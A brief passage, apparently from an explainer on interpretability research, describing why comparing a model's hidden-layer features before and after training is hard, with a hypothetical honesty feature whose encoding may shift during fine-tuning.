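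All this evidence comes from what models write and do. To find out whether reasons change the features behind a decision, researchers would need to compare the model's hidden layers before and after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, explains that this is difficult because training can change how a network encodes its features. A feature found at one stage therefore can't be matched automatically to one at the next. For example, a feature for honesty found after training on the documents might be encoded differently by the end of fine-tuning, even if the model still used it in the same way.
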